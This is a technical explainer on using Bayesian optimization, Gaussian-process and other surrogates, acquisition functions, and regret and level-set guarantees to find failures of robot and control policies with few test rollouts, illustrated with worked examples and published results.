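# Bayesian optimization and learned surrogates for finding robot failures with few rollouts

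## Safety margins, surrogate models and the search for failures

Bayesian optimization finds the lowest or highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, to the results so far and uses the surrogate's predictions to choose the next evaluation. In robot testing, the function measures how safely a robot behaves in a given situation, each evaluation is a test run in simulation or on hardware, and the lowest values are failures. The usual alternative is to pick situations at random, which is simple, but most runs are successes when failures are rare.

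Suppose a robot arm has to place a cup on a table beside a glass vase. The arm's policy is the program that turns its camera images into movements, now usually a trained neural network. A tester can vary where the vase stands, where the cup starts, how slippery the cup is, how bright the room is and where the camera sits. A scenario is one choice of values for all of these, and a rollout is one run of the policy in one scenario. The arm and the cup must stay at least 1 cm from the vase throughout, and the cup must end up within 3 cm of its target. A rollout that breaks either requirement is a failure.

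Mathematically, a scenario is a list of numbers or categories, one for each factor the tester varies. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied three factors on a real robot: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height (three values) and the camera viewpoint (three values). These give 1,089 combinations, hundreds of which are valid for any one task. The paper notes that published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task.

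Random sampling works poorly when failures are rare and rollouts are limited. If the policy fails in 1% of scenarios, a hundred random rollouts will miss every failure about 37% of the time. Random sampling also makes no use of near misses, because it draws each new scenario independently of earlier results. To use them, the tester first needs a number that measures how close each rollout came to failure.

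### From a trajectory to a safety margin

The safety margin is a number that is positive when the rollout met the requirement, negative when it did not, and near zero when it only just met or missed it. The tester computes it from the trajectory, the record of positions and other quantities over time. In the cup example, if the arm came within 3 cm of the vase and the required clearance was 1 cm, the clearance margin is 3 − 1 = 2 cm. If the cup ended up 0.5 cm from its target and the allowed error was 3 cm, the placement margin is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 cm. The policy had to meet both requirements, so the margin of the whole rollout is the smaller number, 2 cm.

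The same two operations, minimum and maximum, cover most requirements. "And" takes the minimum of the margins it joins, and "always" takes the minimum over every moment of the rollout. "Or" and "at some point" take the maximum in the same way. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must fly below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. This means the battery level *b* must be at least 0.3 or the altitude *h* must be below 3 m, so the margin at any moment is max(*b* − 0.3, 3 − *h*). At 20% battery and 3.5 m, the margin is max(−0.1, −0.5) = −0.1, a violation. Falsification researchers call this margin robustness and usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time.

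In the quadcopter's margin, −0.1 represents a tenth of a battery charge and −0.5 represents half a metre. The margin's size guides the search and depends on these units, whereas its sign depends only on the requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the variable with the largest numerical values can dominate the result. Rescaling the variables helps, but it requires their ranges, which a tester may not know in advance.

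### Three validation tasks

A rollout in scenario *x* has margin *f*(*x*). Falsification minimizes *f*(*x*) over all allowed scenarios until it finds one where *f*(*x*) < 0. It does not have to find the true minimum, since any negative value is a failure.

Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from two other tasks. Both of these need something that falsification does without: a probability distribution *p*(*x*) over the scenarios that the robot will meet in use. In the notation above, the three tasks are:

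- **Falsification:** find any *x* with *f*(*x*) < 0.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** among all *x* with *f*(*x*) < 0, find the one with the highest *p*(*x*).
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the probability that *f*(*x*) < 0 when *x* is drawn from *p*.

The worst failure and the most likely failure can be very different. A wet cup, a flickering lamp and a vase almost on top of the target may give the worst margin but never occur together in a real kitchen. The most likely failure might be something ordinary, such as a cup that starts slightly too far to the left. If a falsification campaign produces 40 failures in 100 rollouts, that 40% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the search picked those scenarios for their danger. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each result by the scenario's probability in use, *p*(*x*), divided by the probability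 with which the search chose *x*. The search therefore has to choose its scenarios at random from a known distribution.

One surrogate can serve all three tasks. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. Each run gave only a hit or a miss, with no margin, so they had the surrogate predict a score, which they converted into a failure probability. They then estimated the overall failure probability from the surrogate, which takes very little compute to query. However, this estimate leaves out any failure region the surrogate has missed.

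All of this treats the policy as a black box, meaning that the tester chooses *x* and observes the outcome without analysing the network's weights. Other methods use the weights to prove properties of the network, but Corso and colleagues judge that they generally cannot handle large networks. Their survey sorts black-box methods into optimization (which includes Bayesian optimization), path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling.

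### The Gaussian process

The most common surrogate is the Gaussian process (GP). For every scenario, tried or untried, it gives a normal distribution over the margin, with a mean that serves as the prediction and a standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty. Its central part is the kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), which sets how similar the margins of two scenarios should be. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

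$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *s* is the prior standard deviation, the uncertainty before any rollout, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which similarity fades.

Suppose the tester has run *n* scenarios and collected their margins in a vector **y**. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean and variance at a new scenario *x* are

$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

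$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The vector **k**(*x*) holds the kernel values between the new scenario and each one already run, and the matrix **K** holds the kernel values among those already run. The measurement noise has variance σₙ², and **I** is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near scenarios already run. For a fixed kernel, the shrinkage depends only on which scenarios were run, not on the margins observed.

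One update is short enough to do by hand. Let the tester vary only the position of the vase, measured in units of 10 cm, and take *s* = 2 cm, ℓ = 1 and no noise. The first rollout, at *x* = 0, is the one above with a margin of 2 cm. With a single observation, **K** is just the number 2² = 4. One length scale away, at *x* = 1, the kernel value is 4 × e^(−1/2) = 2.426, so

- the mean is (2.426 / 4) × 2 = 1.21 cm;
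- the variance is 4 − 2.426² / 4 = 2.53, a standard deviation of 1.59 cm;
- the chance of a negative margin is the probability that a normal variable falls more than 1.21 / 1.59 = 0.76 standard deviations below its mean, about 22%.

The same sum at other distances gives:

| Distance from the rollout (length scales) | Mean margin (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
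| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.59 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.98 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 50% |

The 50% in the last row reflects a lack of nearby rollouts. The prior mean of 0 lies on the failure boundary, so the model assigns a 50% chance of failure to any scenario far from all rollouts. With a prior mean of 2 cm and the same standard deviation, that chance would be 16%.

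Now suppose that the gripper touches the vase in the second rollout, at *x* = 3. The clearance is 0 and the margin is −1 cm. At *x* = 4, where no rollout has been run, the predicted mean drops to −0.62 cm and the chance of failure rises from 50% to about 65%. Predicting a higher risk near the failure relies on the margin changing smoothly from one scenario to the next, and contact between objects can make it change abruptly.

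The right length scale isn't known in advance, so Liao and colleagues give each factor its own and re-estimate them all in every round, choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. A factor with a very long length scale has little effect on the outcome, so the fitted model also shows which factors matter. Moss and colleagues instead fix the length scale and use a rougher kernel, from the Matérn family, because it allows more variation between neighbouring scenarios. With either method, the time needed for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts take about a thousand times as long to fit. This hardly matters for a few hundred rollouts on a robot but becomes a problem with a fast simulator that produces many thousands.

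### Other surrogates

A random forest averages many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the scenario, and it can learn a failure probability from pass-or-fail results alone. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. It scores each candidate scene by both its predicted failure probability and its distance from scenes already run. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that start from different random weights, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. A mixture density network is a single network that outputs a blend of several normal distributions, which suits a scenario where the cup either lands cleanly or falls.

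Some recent surrogates are very different from GPs. *DreamTest* (2026) uses world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will unfold, to guide the testing of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). It first measures whether a surrogate ranks failures above passes, and then whether good ranking leads to more new failures under a fixed simulation budget. Good ranking does not guarantee more new failures, because the search algorithm also affects which failures are found.

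### The loop

Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, set out the procedure for falsification. With the preparation included, it runs as follows:

1. Decide which variables to vary and over what ranges, define the margin, and fix the budget, for instance 200 rollouts.
2. Run the policy in a small number of random scenarios and compute their margins. If one is negative, the search has already succeeded.
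3. Fit the surrogate to all results so far.
4. Choose the scenario with the best value of the acquisition function, a score that weighs a low predicted margin against high uncertainty.
5. Run the policy in that scenario and compute the margin.
6. If the margin is negative, report the failure and stop. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

Step 4 is itself an optimization problem, but a cheap one, since it queries the surrogate and not the robot.

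An engineer who only wants to know whether a requirement can be violated can stop at the first failure. A tester who wants many different failures has to let the loop continue, and then the 65% in the example above becomes a problem, because the scenarios with the highest predicted chance of failure are right beside the failure already found. A search guided only by the prediction will keep reporting the same collision with the vase a few millimetres further along. Liao and colleagues run almost the same loop to learn how well the policy performs everywhere, so their acquisition functions reward only reducing uncertainty.

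### How falsification took up Gaussian processes

Engineers were searching for the scenarios that minimize a control system's safety margin well before they used GPs to do it. Tools such as S-TaLiRo, released in 2011, relied on general search methods such as simulated annealing, which accepts moves to worse scenarios less and less often as the search goes on. GPs came into use around 2016, when *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Sabato and Kong, 2016) applied them to the related problem of inferring from simulations which requirements a system satisfies. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) noted that earlier falsification with GPs had covered only requirements that apply under some triggering condition, and extended the idea to general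 ones. Its method computes the probability that the margin is negative, as in the table above, and draws the next scenario in proportion to it. A year later Ghosh and colleagues applied the approach to simulated robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with a separate GP for each condition in the requirement. In one test, a simulated planar robot had to reach a target, with six uncertain quantities such as the target's position. They gave Bayesian optimization and random sampling 200 rollouts each and repeated the comparison ten times. Random sampling found fewer failures, and in three of the ten repeats it found none.

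A search that needs fewer rollouts can still take longer. Silvetti and colleagues compared their GP-based method with the best of three S-TaLiRo algorithms on a model of a car's automatic transmission, running 50 searches per requirement. On an easy requirement, their method needed 4.4 simulations on average, and plain random sampling, the best of the three algorithms in that case, needed 5.2. A harder requirement forbids the car to pass 75 km/h within ten seconds if the engine stays below 4,000 revolutions per minute. There, their method needed 8.5 simulations and S-TaLiRo 43, though the S-TaLiRo figure varied widely between searches. Their method still took 9.1 seconds to S-TaLiRo's 4.9, because fitting the GP takes longer than simulating this model, which takes about a tenth of a second. If each rollout took one minute, the same searches would take about 9 minutes and 43 minutes.

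## Theory: how the next scenario is chosen and what can be guaranteed

The number of rollouts a search saves depends mainly on step 4 of the loop, the choice of the next scenario. The acquisition function weighs the predicted margin *m*(*x*) against the standard deviation σ(*x*), and relying on only one of the two works badly. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues explain in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) that a search that always runs the scenario with the best prediction tends to get stuck in a shallow optimum. A search that always runs the most uncertain scenario uses rollouts in regions unlikely to contain an optimum. With a fixed kernel, it would run the same scenarios whatever the results.

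### Six acquisition functions

The lower confidence bound is the predicted margin minus *w* standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(x) = m(x) - w\,\sigma(x)$$

The search runs the scenario with the lowest value. A larger weight *w* favours uncertain scenarios. When the aim is to maximize a function, the same rule adds the standard deviations, so theorists call it GP-UCB, for upper confidence bound.

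The probability of improvement is the chance that the margin falls below a target τ:

$$P(f(x)<\tau) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau-m(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ordinary Bayesian optimization sets τ to the lowest margin found so far. In falsification, this can favor scenarios that lower the margin without causing a failure, for example from 5 cm to 4 cm. Ramezani and colleagues therefore fixed τ in advance and tried 0 and −1.

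Expected improvement also takes into account how large the improvement would be. If *f*\* is the lowest margin so far and φ is the standard normal density, then

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (f^*-m(x))\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{f^*-m(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Thompson sampling makes a random choice. It draws one complete function from the Gaussian process, a possible version of the margin that fits the results so far, and runs the scenario where this function is lowest:

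$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_x \hat f(x), \qquad \hat f \sim \mathrm{GP}(m,\,a^2 k_n)$$

The kernel *k*ₙ describes the uncertainty that remains after *n* rollouts. In practice *a* is usually 1. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) describes the version with proved guarantees, in which *a* grows as the search goes on.

Entropy search runs the scenario that should most reduce the uncertainty about where the worst scenario *x*\* lies:

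$$\mathrm{ES}(x) = H[x^*\mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[x^*\mid D\cup\{(x,y)\}]$$

*H* is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), *D* is the set of results so far, and *y* is the margin that a rollout at *x* might give. A tester with several simulators can divide this gain by the amount of computation the run uses. The same idea works for other unknowns. If the unknown is the whole margin function, Srinivas and colleagues show that the best single rollout is the one with the largest σ(*x*).

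The straddle rule traces the failure boundary, where the margin is 0:

$$\mathrm{straddle}(x)=w\,\sigma(x)-|m(x)|$$

The score is highest where the predicted margin is close to 0, the uncertainty is large, or both. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule to a 2005 paper, which proposed it as a heuristic without theoretical analysis.

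### One choice among three candidates

Suppose three scenarios remain untested and their margins are independent. The predicted margins and standard deviations, in centimetres, are A (0.02, 0.05), B (0.60, 0.50) and C (0.30, 0.20). The lowest margin observed so far is 0.10 cm. A is predicted to come very close to failing. B is predicted to be safe, but that prediction is very uncertain.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
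|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a margin below 0 | 34% | 12% | 7% | A |
| Chance of a margin below −0.1 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 2.3% | B |
| Lower confidence bound, *w* = 2 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.10 | B |
| Expected improvement on 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.017 | A |
| Expected improvement on 0 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.006 | B |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 80% | 12% | 8% | usually A |
| Straddle, *w* = 2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.10 | B |

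Small changes to a rule reverse the choice. Moving the target from 0 to −0.1 rules out A, whose margin almost certainly lies between −0.1 and 0.14, and makes B the best choice. Expected improvement measured from 0 also favours B, because if B fails, it probably fails by a lot. Entropy search chooses B if the goal is to learn the margins themselves, but A if the goal is to learn which of the three scenarios fail, because A's probability of failure is closest to 50%.

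The weight *w* matters just as much. The lower confidence bound picks A when *w* is below about 1.29 and B when it is above. Ramezani and colleagues used a formula common in practice, *w* = √(0.125 log(2*j* + 1)) after *j* simulations, which gives 0.81 after 100 simulations and 0.97 after 1,000, so the search would pick A. The formula behind the guarantee of Srinivas and colleagues gives about 6.3 on the hundredth rollout, for 1,000 possible scenarios and 95% confidence, so the search would pick B. Inatsu and colleagues criticize such theoretical weights as too cautious to work well in practice.

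### Different goals need different rules

If the budget allows just one more rollout and any failure will do, the best rule is to run the scenario most likely to have a margin below 0. With more rollouts left, A is less attractive because the tester would learn little if it passed. The surrogate has already predicted its margin to within a few hundredths of a centimetre. B is less likely to fail, but its result would change the predictions for all nearby scenarios.

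The lower confidence bound and the straddle rule agree in the example only because all three predicted margins are positive. A fourth scenario, D, with a predicted margin of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, would almost certainly fail. The lower confidence bound rule would pick D next because its bound is −0.80, but the straddle rule would rank it last, with a score of −0.40. The straddle rule is therefore good for finding where failures begin but poor for collecting severe ones.

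*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) uses the straddle rule to learn which settings make a robot skill succeed. Finding the best setting or predicting the score accurately everywhere would need different rules. The paper gives the surrogate's standard deviation a weight of 1.96. A negative straddle score then means that, under the surrogate, the scenario has less than a 5% chance of lying on the other side of the boundary between success and failure, so another rollout there would probably be wasted.

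None of the six scores rewards a failure for being different from earlier ones. A tester who wants many different failures has to add a reward for distance, as Kanwal and colleagues do, or reserve part of the budget for exploration.

To estimate the failure probability, the rule should also account for *p*(*x*), the distribution of scenarios in use, because an error about the boundary matters more when the robot often meets the scenarios it affects.

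### Bayesian Safety Validation

Bayesian Safety Validation, the method that Moss and colleagues applied to the runway detector, uses three rules in every round: one for exploration, one for the boundary and one for likely failures. A GP predicts values of any size, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the method converts each pass or fail before fitting. It replaces a failure by *y* = 1 − ε and a pass by *y* = ε, where ε is a small number, and then applies the logit function:

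$$z = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{y}{1-y}$$

The constant *s* sets how steeply predictions change between pass and fail. The GP fits the *z* values, and the inverse formula turns its predictions back into failure probabilities. With ε = 0.01 and *s* = 1, a failure becomes 4.6 and a pass −4.6. The kernel used here shrinks by a factor of e with each length scale of distance, so the prediction one length scale from a single failure is 4.6 / e = 1.69, which converts to a failure probability of about 85%.

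Let *g*(*x*) be the predicted failure probability, σ(*x*) the surrogate's uncertainty and *t* the number of the round. Each round adds three scenarios:

- **Exploration:** the scenario with the highest σ(*x*) · *p*(*x*)^(1/α*t*), where α is a constant.
- **Boundary refinement:** the scenario with the highest [*g*(*x*)(1 − *g*(*x*)) + 0.1σ(*x*)] · *p*(*x*)^(1/α*t*). The product *g*(1 − *g*) peaks at *g* = 0.5, the predicted boundary.
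- **Failure sampling:** a random draw from the scenarios where *g*(*x*) + 0.1σ(*x*) is at least 0.5, with probability proportional to that sum times *p*(*x*).

The exponent 1/(α*t*) makes the search start with common scenarios and spread out later. With α = 1, a scenario that is 1,000 times as likely as another gets 1,000 times the weight in round 1, twice the weight in round 10 and 7% more weight in round 100.

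At the end, the method estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. It queries the surrogate at the points *x*ᵢ of a 500-by-500 grid and weights each predicted failure by how often the scenario occurs in use:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ge 0.5]}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere. For systems that can pass on one run of a scenario and fail on another, Moss and colleagues instead weight the outcomes they observed.

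Bayesian Safety Validation was compared with two other methods on three artificial two-variable problems with known failure probabilities. "Representative" has a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, "Squares" has two separate square regions, and "Mixture" has three smooth ones. The other methods were plain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws scenarios from *p*(*x*), and population Monte Carlo, which keeps adjusting the distribution it draws from. Each had 252,500 samples per repeat. Bayesian Safety Validation reached a smaller error with under 1,000 samples on every problem, and with close to 100 on Representative and Squares. Plain Monte Carlo never produced an estimate on Representative, where failures are extremely rare.

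That comparison changes both the surrogate and the choice of scenarios. To isolate the choice, Moss and colleagues also fitted the same GP to 999 scenarios selected in other ways, including Latin hypercube and Sobol designs, which spread points evenly over the space. The relative error in the failure probability was:

| Problem | Uniform random | Latin hypercube | Sobol | Grid | Bayesian Safety Validation |
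|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Squares | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Mixture | 4.9% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The even designs predicted pass or fail correctly for about 99% of the space in all three problems, but on Representative their estimates of the failure probability were off by up to 58%. Some of their errors evidently fell in the small part of the failure region that matters most under *p*(*x*). On Mixture, a plain grid did almost as well as the adaptive search.

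A further test on Squares shows how far the goals conflict. Each version of the method had 90 runs, and the figures are averages over five repeats:

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling alone found by far the most failures but estimated the failure probability poorly. Boundary refinement alone did worst, because without exploration it can keep refining one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone estimated the probability almost as well as all three rules together, but it found few failures. The three rules together also found a more likely failure than any other version did.

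Bayesian Safety Validation found 571 failures in 999 simulated approaches with the runway detector, spread over several separate regions. It estimated the failure probability in use at 0.58%, so plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. The standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate would then be about 41% of the true value, and reducing it to 10% would take roughly 17,000 runs. The Bayesian Safety Validation estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but it could still be wrong, and the detector's true failure probability is not known.

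The method also worked on a simulated agent whose outcome varies between identical runs. The agent fails with a probability of about 0.04%, but about 9% of the method's runs ended in failure. All these systems have only one or two variables. A grid with 500 values per variable has 250,000 points for two variables and about 1.6 × 10^16 for six, so a robot test with many factors would need a different way to compute the estimate.

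### What regret bounds guarantee

The experiments above cover particular systems. Mathematical guarantees cover every function that satisfies certain assumptions, and most of them concern regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best point. For a search that minimizes the margin, the regret after *T* rollouts is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x_t)-f(x^*)\big)$$

where *x*\* is the scenario with the lowest margin. Srinivas and colleagues proved the first such bounds for GP-UCB. Their simplest theorem assumes a finite set of *N* scenarios and a margin function drawn at random from the same GP that the search uses. If the weight on rollout *t* is *w*ₜ = √(2 log(*N t*²π²/6δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every *T*,

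$$R_T \le w_T\sqrt{C\,T\,\gamma_T}, \qquad C=\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}$$

As before, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The maximum information gain, γ_*T*, is the most information that any *T* rollouts could provide about the margin function. It grows slowly with *T* for smooth functions, because each result also provides a lot of information about the margin in nearby scenarios.

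Falsification depends on the lowest margin found, which is no higher than the average over all *T* rollouts and therefore lies within *R*_*T* / *T* of the true minimum. If the worst scenario has a margin of −2 cm, the search must have found a failure by the time the bound on *R*_*T* / *T* drops below 2 cm. If the worst margin is −0.1 cm, the bound has to drop below 0.1 cm. The guarantee therefore needs more rollouts for shallow failures than for deep ones. The tester also cannot use the theorem to tell when the search is done, because computing the regret requires knowing *f*(*x*\*).

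The number of factors largely determines how fast the bound falls. Under the original bound for the Matérn family of kernels, with smoothness ν = 5/2 and *d* = 10 factors, halving the average regret would take about 70 trillion times as many rollouts. Vakili and colleagues found a much tighter limit on the information gain, which reduces this to 64 times. Their rate for the average regret, *T*^(−ν/(2ν+*d*)), matches the best that any algorithm can achieve in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

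Simulators without random noise allow faster progress. Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, proved that the gap between the best rollout and the optimum then shrinks as *T*^(−ν/*d*), which also matches the known worst-case limit up to logarithmic factors. For ν = 5/2, shrinking the bound tenfold takes this many times more rollouts:

| Factors varied | Without noise | With noise |
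|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 630 |
| 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 100 million | 10 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they describe the hardest functions that the assumptions allow. A real margin may depend on only three of twenty factors, in which case a search can do far better. The squared-exponential kernel gives much faster rates, but only if the function is extremely smooth.

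These bounds don't prove that learning from results helps, because a method that ignores the observed margins and always runs the most uncertain scenario has the same *T*^(−ν/*d*) rate as GP-UCB. But in Iwazaki's two-variable tests, GP-UCB had lower cumulative regret, averaged over 3,000 runs, than two algorithms that already had nearly optimal guarantees. The evidence for adaptive search therefore comes mainly from experiments, and later sections compare acquisition functions on harder systems.

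### Smoothness and the length scale

Iwazaki assumes that the margin belongs to the class of functions the kernel can describe, rather than that it is a random draw from a GP. He also assumes that its norm, a measure of how strongly it varies, is at most a known number *B*. Without noise, the true margin then lies within *B*σ(*x*) of the prediction *m*(*x*) everywhere. So if *m*(*x*) − *B*σ(*x*) were positive for every scenario, the tester would have a proof of safety.

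This proof depends on the assumed *B* and kernel, and rollouts alone cannot confirm either. A narrow failure region could lie between the tested scenarios without contradicting any result so far, if the true *B* is larger or the true length scale shorter than the tester assumed. Even with the right values, the proof needs rollouts close together. If each factor spans five length scales, a grid of cells one length scale wide has 25 cells for two factors and nearly 10 million for ten.

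The vase example from the previous section shows how much the length scale matters. The only rollout had a margin of 2 cm, and with a length scale of 10 cm, the chance of failure 10 cm away was 22%. If the tester assumes a length scale of 30 cm instead, the predicted margin at that point rises from 1.21 to 1.89 cm and the standard deviation falls from 1.59 to 0.65 cm. The chance of failure drops to 0.2%, so the search would probably go elsewhere.

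Most testers estimate the length scale from the data, which the standard theorems do not cover. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, warn that wrong kernel settings often lead a search to a poor local optimum. Their algorithm slowly adapts the kernel to allow for increasingly complicated functions. They proved that it still converges to the true optimum, though it requires extra exploration. According to *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024), the usual estimate, the length scale that makes the data most probable, is not guaranteed to approach the right value for a fixed unknown function. Such guarantees exist only if the function is a draw from a GP, and only in the limit of many observations.

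### Guarantees for the failure boundary

Level-set estimation divides all scenarios into those with a margin above a threshold and those below it. With a threshold of 0, these are the passes and the failures. LSE, a 2013 algorithm, classifies a scenario as a pass if the whole confidence interval *m*(*x*) ± *w*σ(*x*) is above 0 and as a failure if the whole interval is below 0. Otherwise the scenario stays undecided. With *w* = 2, candidates A, B and C are all undecided because their intervals include 0. B's, for example, runs from −0.40 to 1.60. Inatsu and colleagues report that LSE's final classification is provably correct with high probability, up to a tolerance that the user chooses. The proof requires the weight *w* to keep growing during the search.

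Inatsu and colleagues' own method, the randomized straddle, avoids the growing weight. In each round it draws *w*² from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so *w* averages about 1.25. It also sets negative scores to 0. In the three-candidate example it would pick A about 49% of the time and B about 44%, and in the remaining 8% all three would score 0. The loss is 0 for a correctly classified scenario and, for a misclassified one, the distance between its true margin and the threshold. Inatsu and colleagues proved that the expected value of this loss, averaged over all scenarios, shrinks at least as fast as √(γₜ/*t*) after *t* rollouts.

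Because the loss is an average over scenarios, it can be small even when the method misses a serious failure. For example, missing a region that covers 0.1% of scenarios and has an average margin of −1 cm adds only 0.001 cm to the loss. The theorem also assumes that the margin function is a random draw from a GP with a known kernel. According to *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), GP-based level-set methods require the function to be at least continuous. A margin that jumps when a gripper loses its hold does not meet this requirement.

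### What it means when a search finds no failure

With most falsification methods, the tester can conclude nothing if the budget runs out before a failure appears. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case. It starts with the whole space of scenarios as one region, runs a few initial scenarios, and uses expected improvement to choose more. It then fits a GP to that region alone. If even a pessimistic estimate of the lowest margin is above 0, the method labels the region as passing. If even an optimistic estimate of the highest margin is below 0, it labels the region as failing. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It continues to run some scenarios in labelled regions, in proportion to the predicted chance of failure, and can remove a label if new results contradict it.

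Having a separate GP for each region lets Part-X handle some discontinuities. The theory assumes that the margin is bounded, that it is smooth within each of a collection of regions, and that the same scenario always gives the same result. It also assumes known kernel settings and an initial GP that passes cross-validation, a check of its predictions against results left out of the fit. Under these assumptions, the method gives a bound on the volume of scenarios with the wrong label, together with a minimum probability that the bound holds. In a region with *n* runs, the term that limits the error is

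$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/q)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n}$$

where α is the significance level and *q* is a probability taken from the region's own GP. For *q* = 0.1 and α = 0.05, δ is about 16% with 100 runs and 2% with 1,000. The guarantee for several regions multiplies the factors 1 − δ together. With 20 regions and 100 runs in each, the product is only 3%, which is of no practical use. With 1,000 runs in each, 20,000 in total, it is 67%. A fast simulator can supply that many runs, but a physical robot can't.

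Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system that should keep it from hitting the ground. They varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and repeated the search 50 times with up to 5,000 runs each. For comparison, they made 250,000 random runs at each starting altitude. The table gives the number of repeats, out of 50, that found at least one crash:

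| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random runs found no crash, although crashes exist. Part-X found a crash in only four of 50 repeats, so a tester who ran it once would most likely have found none. The worst margin it found there was −0.04 feet, about a centimetre below ground level. A tenth of a foot higher, Part-X found no crash but still estimated that about three in a million scenarios fail, with an interval from zero to about nine in a million, which leaves open whether any failures exist. In the journal version of *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues suggest using such estimates to decide when to stop, adding runs until the probability of undiscovered failures is acceptably low. They leave systems with random outcomes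 to future work.

Random sampling gives a simpler bound that needs no surrogate. If *n* independent random runs all pass, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is 12 in a million for the 250,000 runs at 2,338.4 feet, and 1.5% for 200 random rollouts of a robot policy. The bound doesn't depend on the number of factors or on how abruptly the margin changes. It doesn't apply to a guided search that finds no failures in 200 rollouts, because the search did not draw its scenarios independently from the distribution in use. The search may well have tested more dangerous scenarios, but estimating a failure probability from its results requires the surrogate to be right about the scenarios that were never run.

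## Measuring a failure search and counting distinct failures

Whether one search beats another depends on what the tester counts. Six measures are common:

| Measure | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts to first failure | Rollouts up to and including the first failure | Everything after that failure |
| Failures per budget | Failures in *N* rollouts; dividing by *N* gives the failure rate | Whether the failures are alike |
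| Share of successful searches | Fraction of repeated searches that find any failure | How many failures each one finds |
| Distinct failures | Groups that remain after merging similar failures | How likely each group is in use |
| Coverage | How well the scenarios already run fill the space | Whether they failed |
| Error in failure probability | Difference between estimate and true value, divided by the true value | How many failures the search found |

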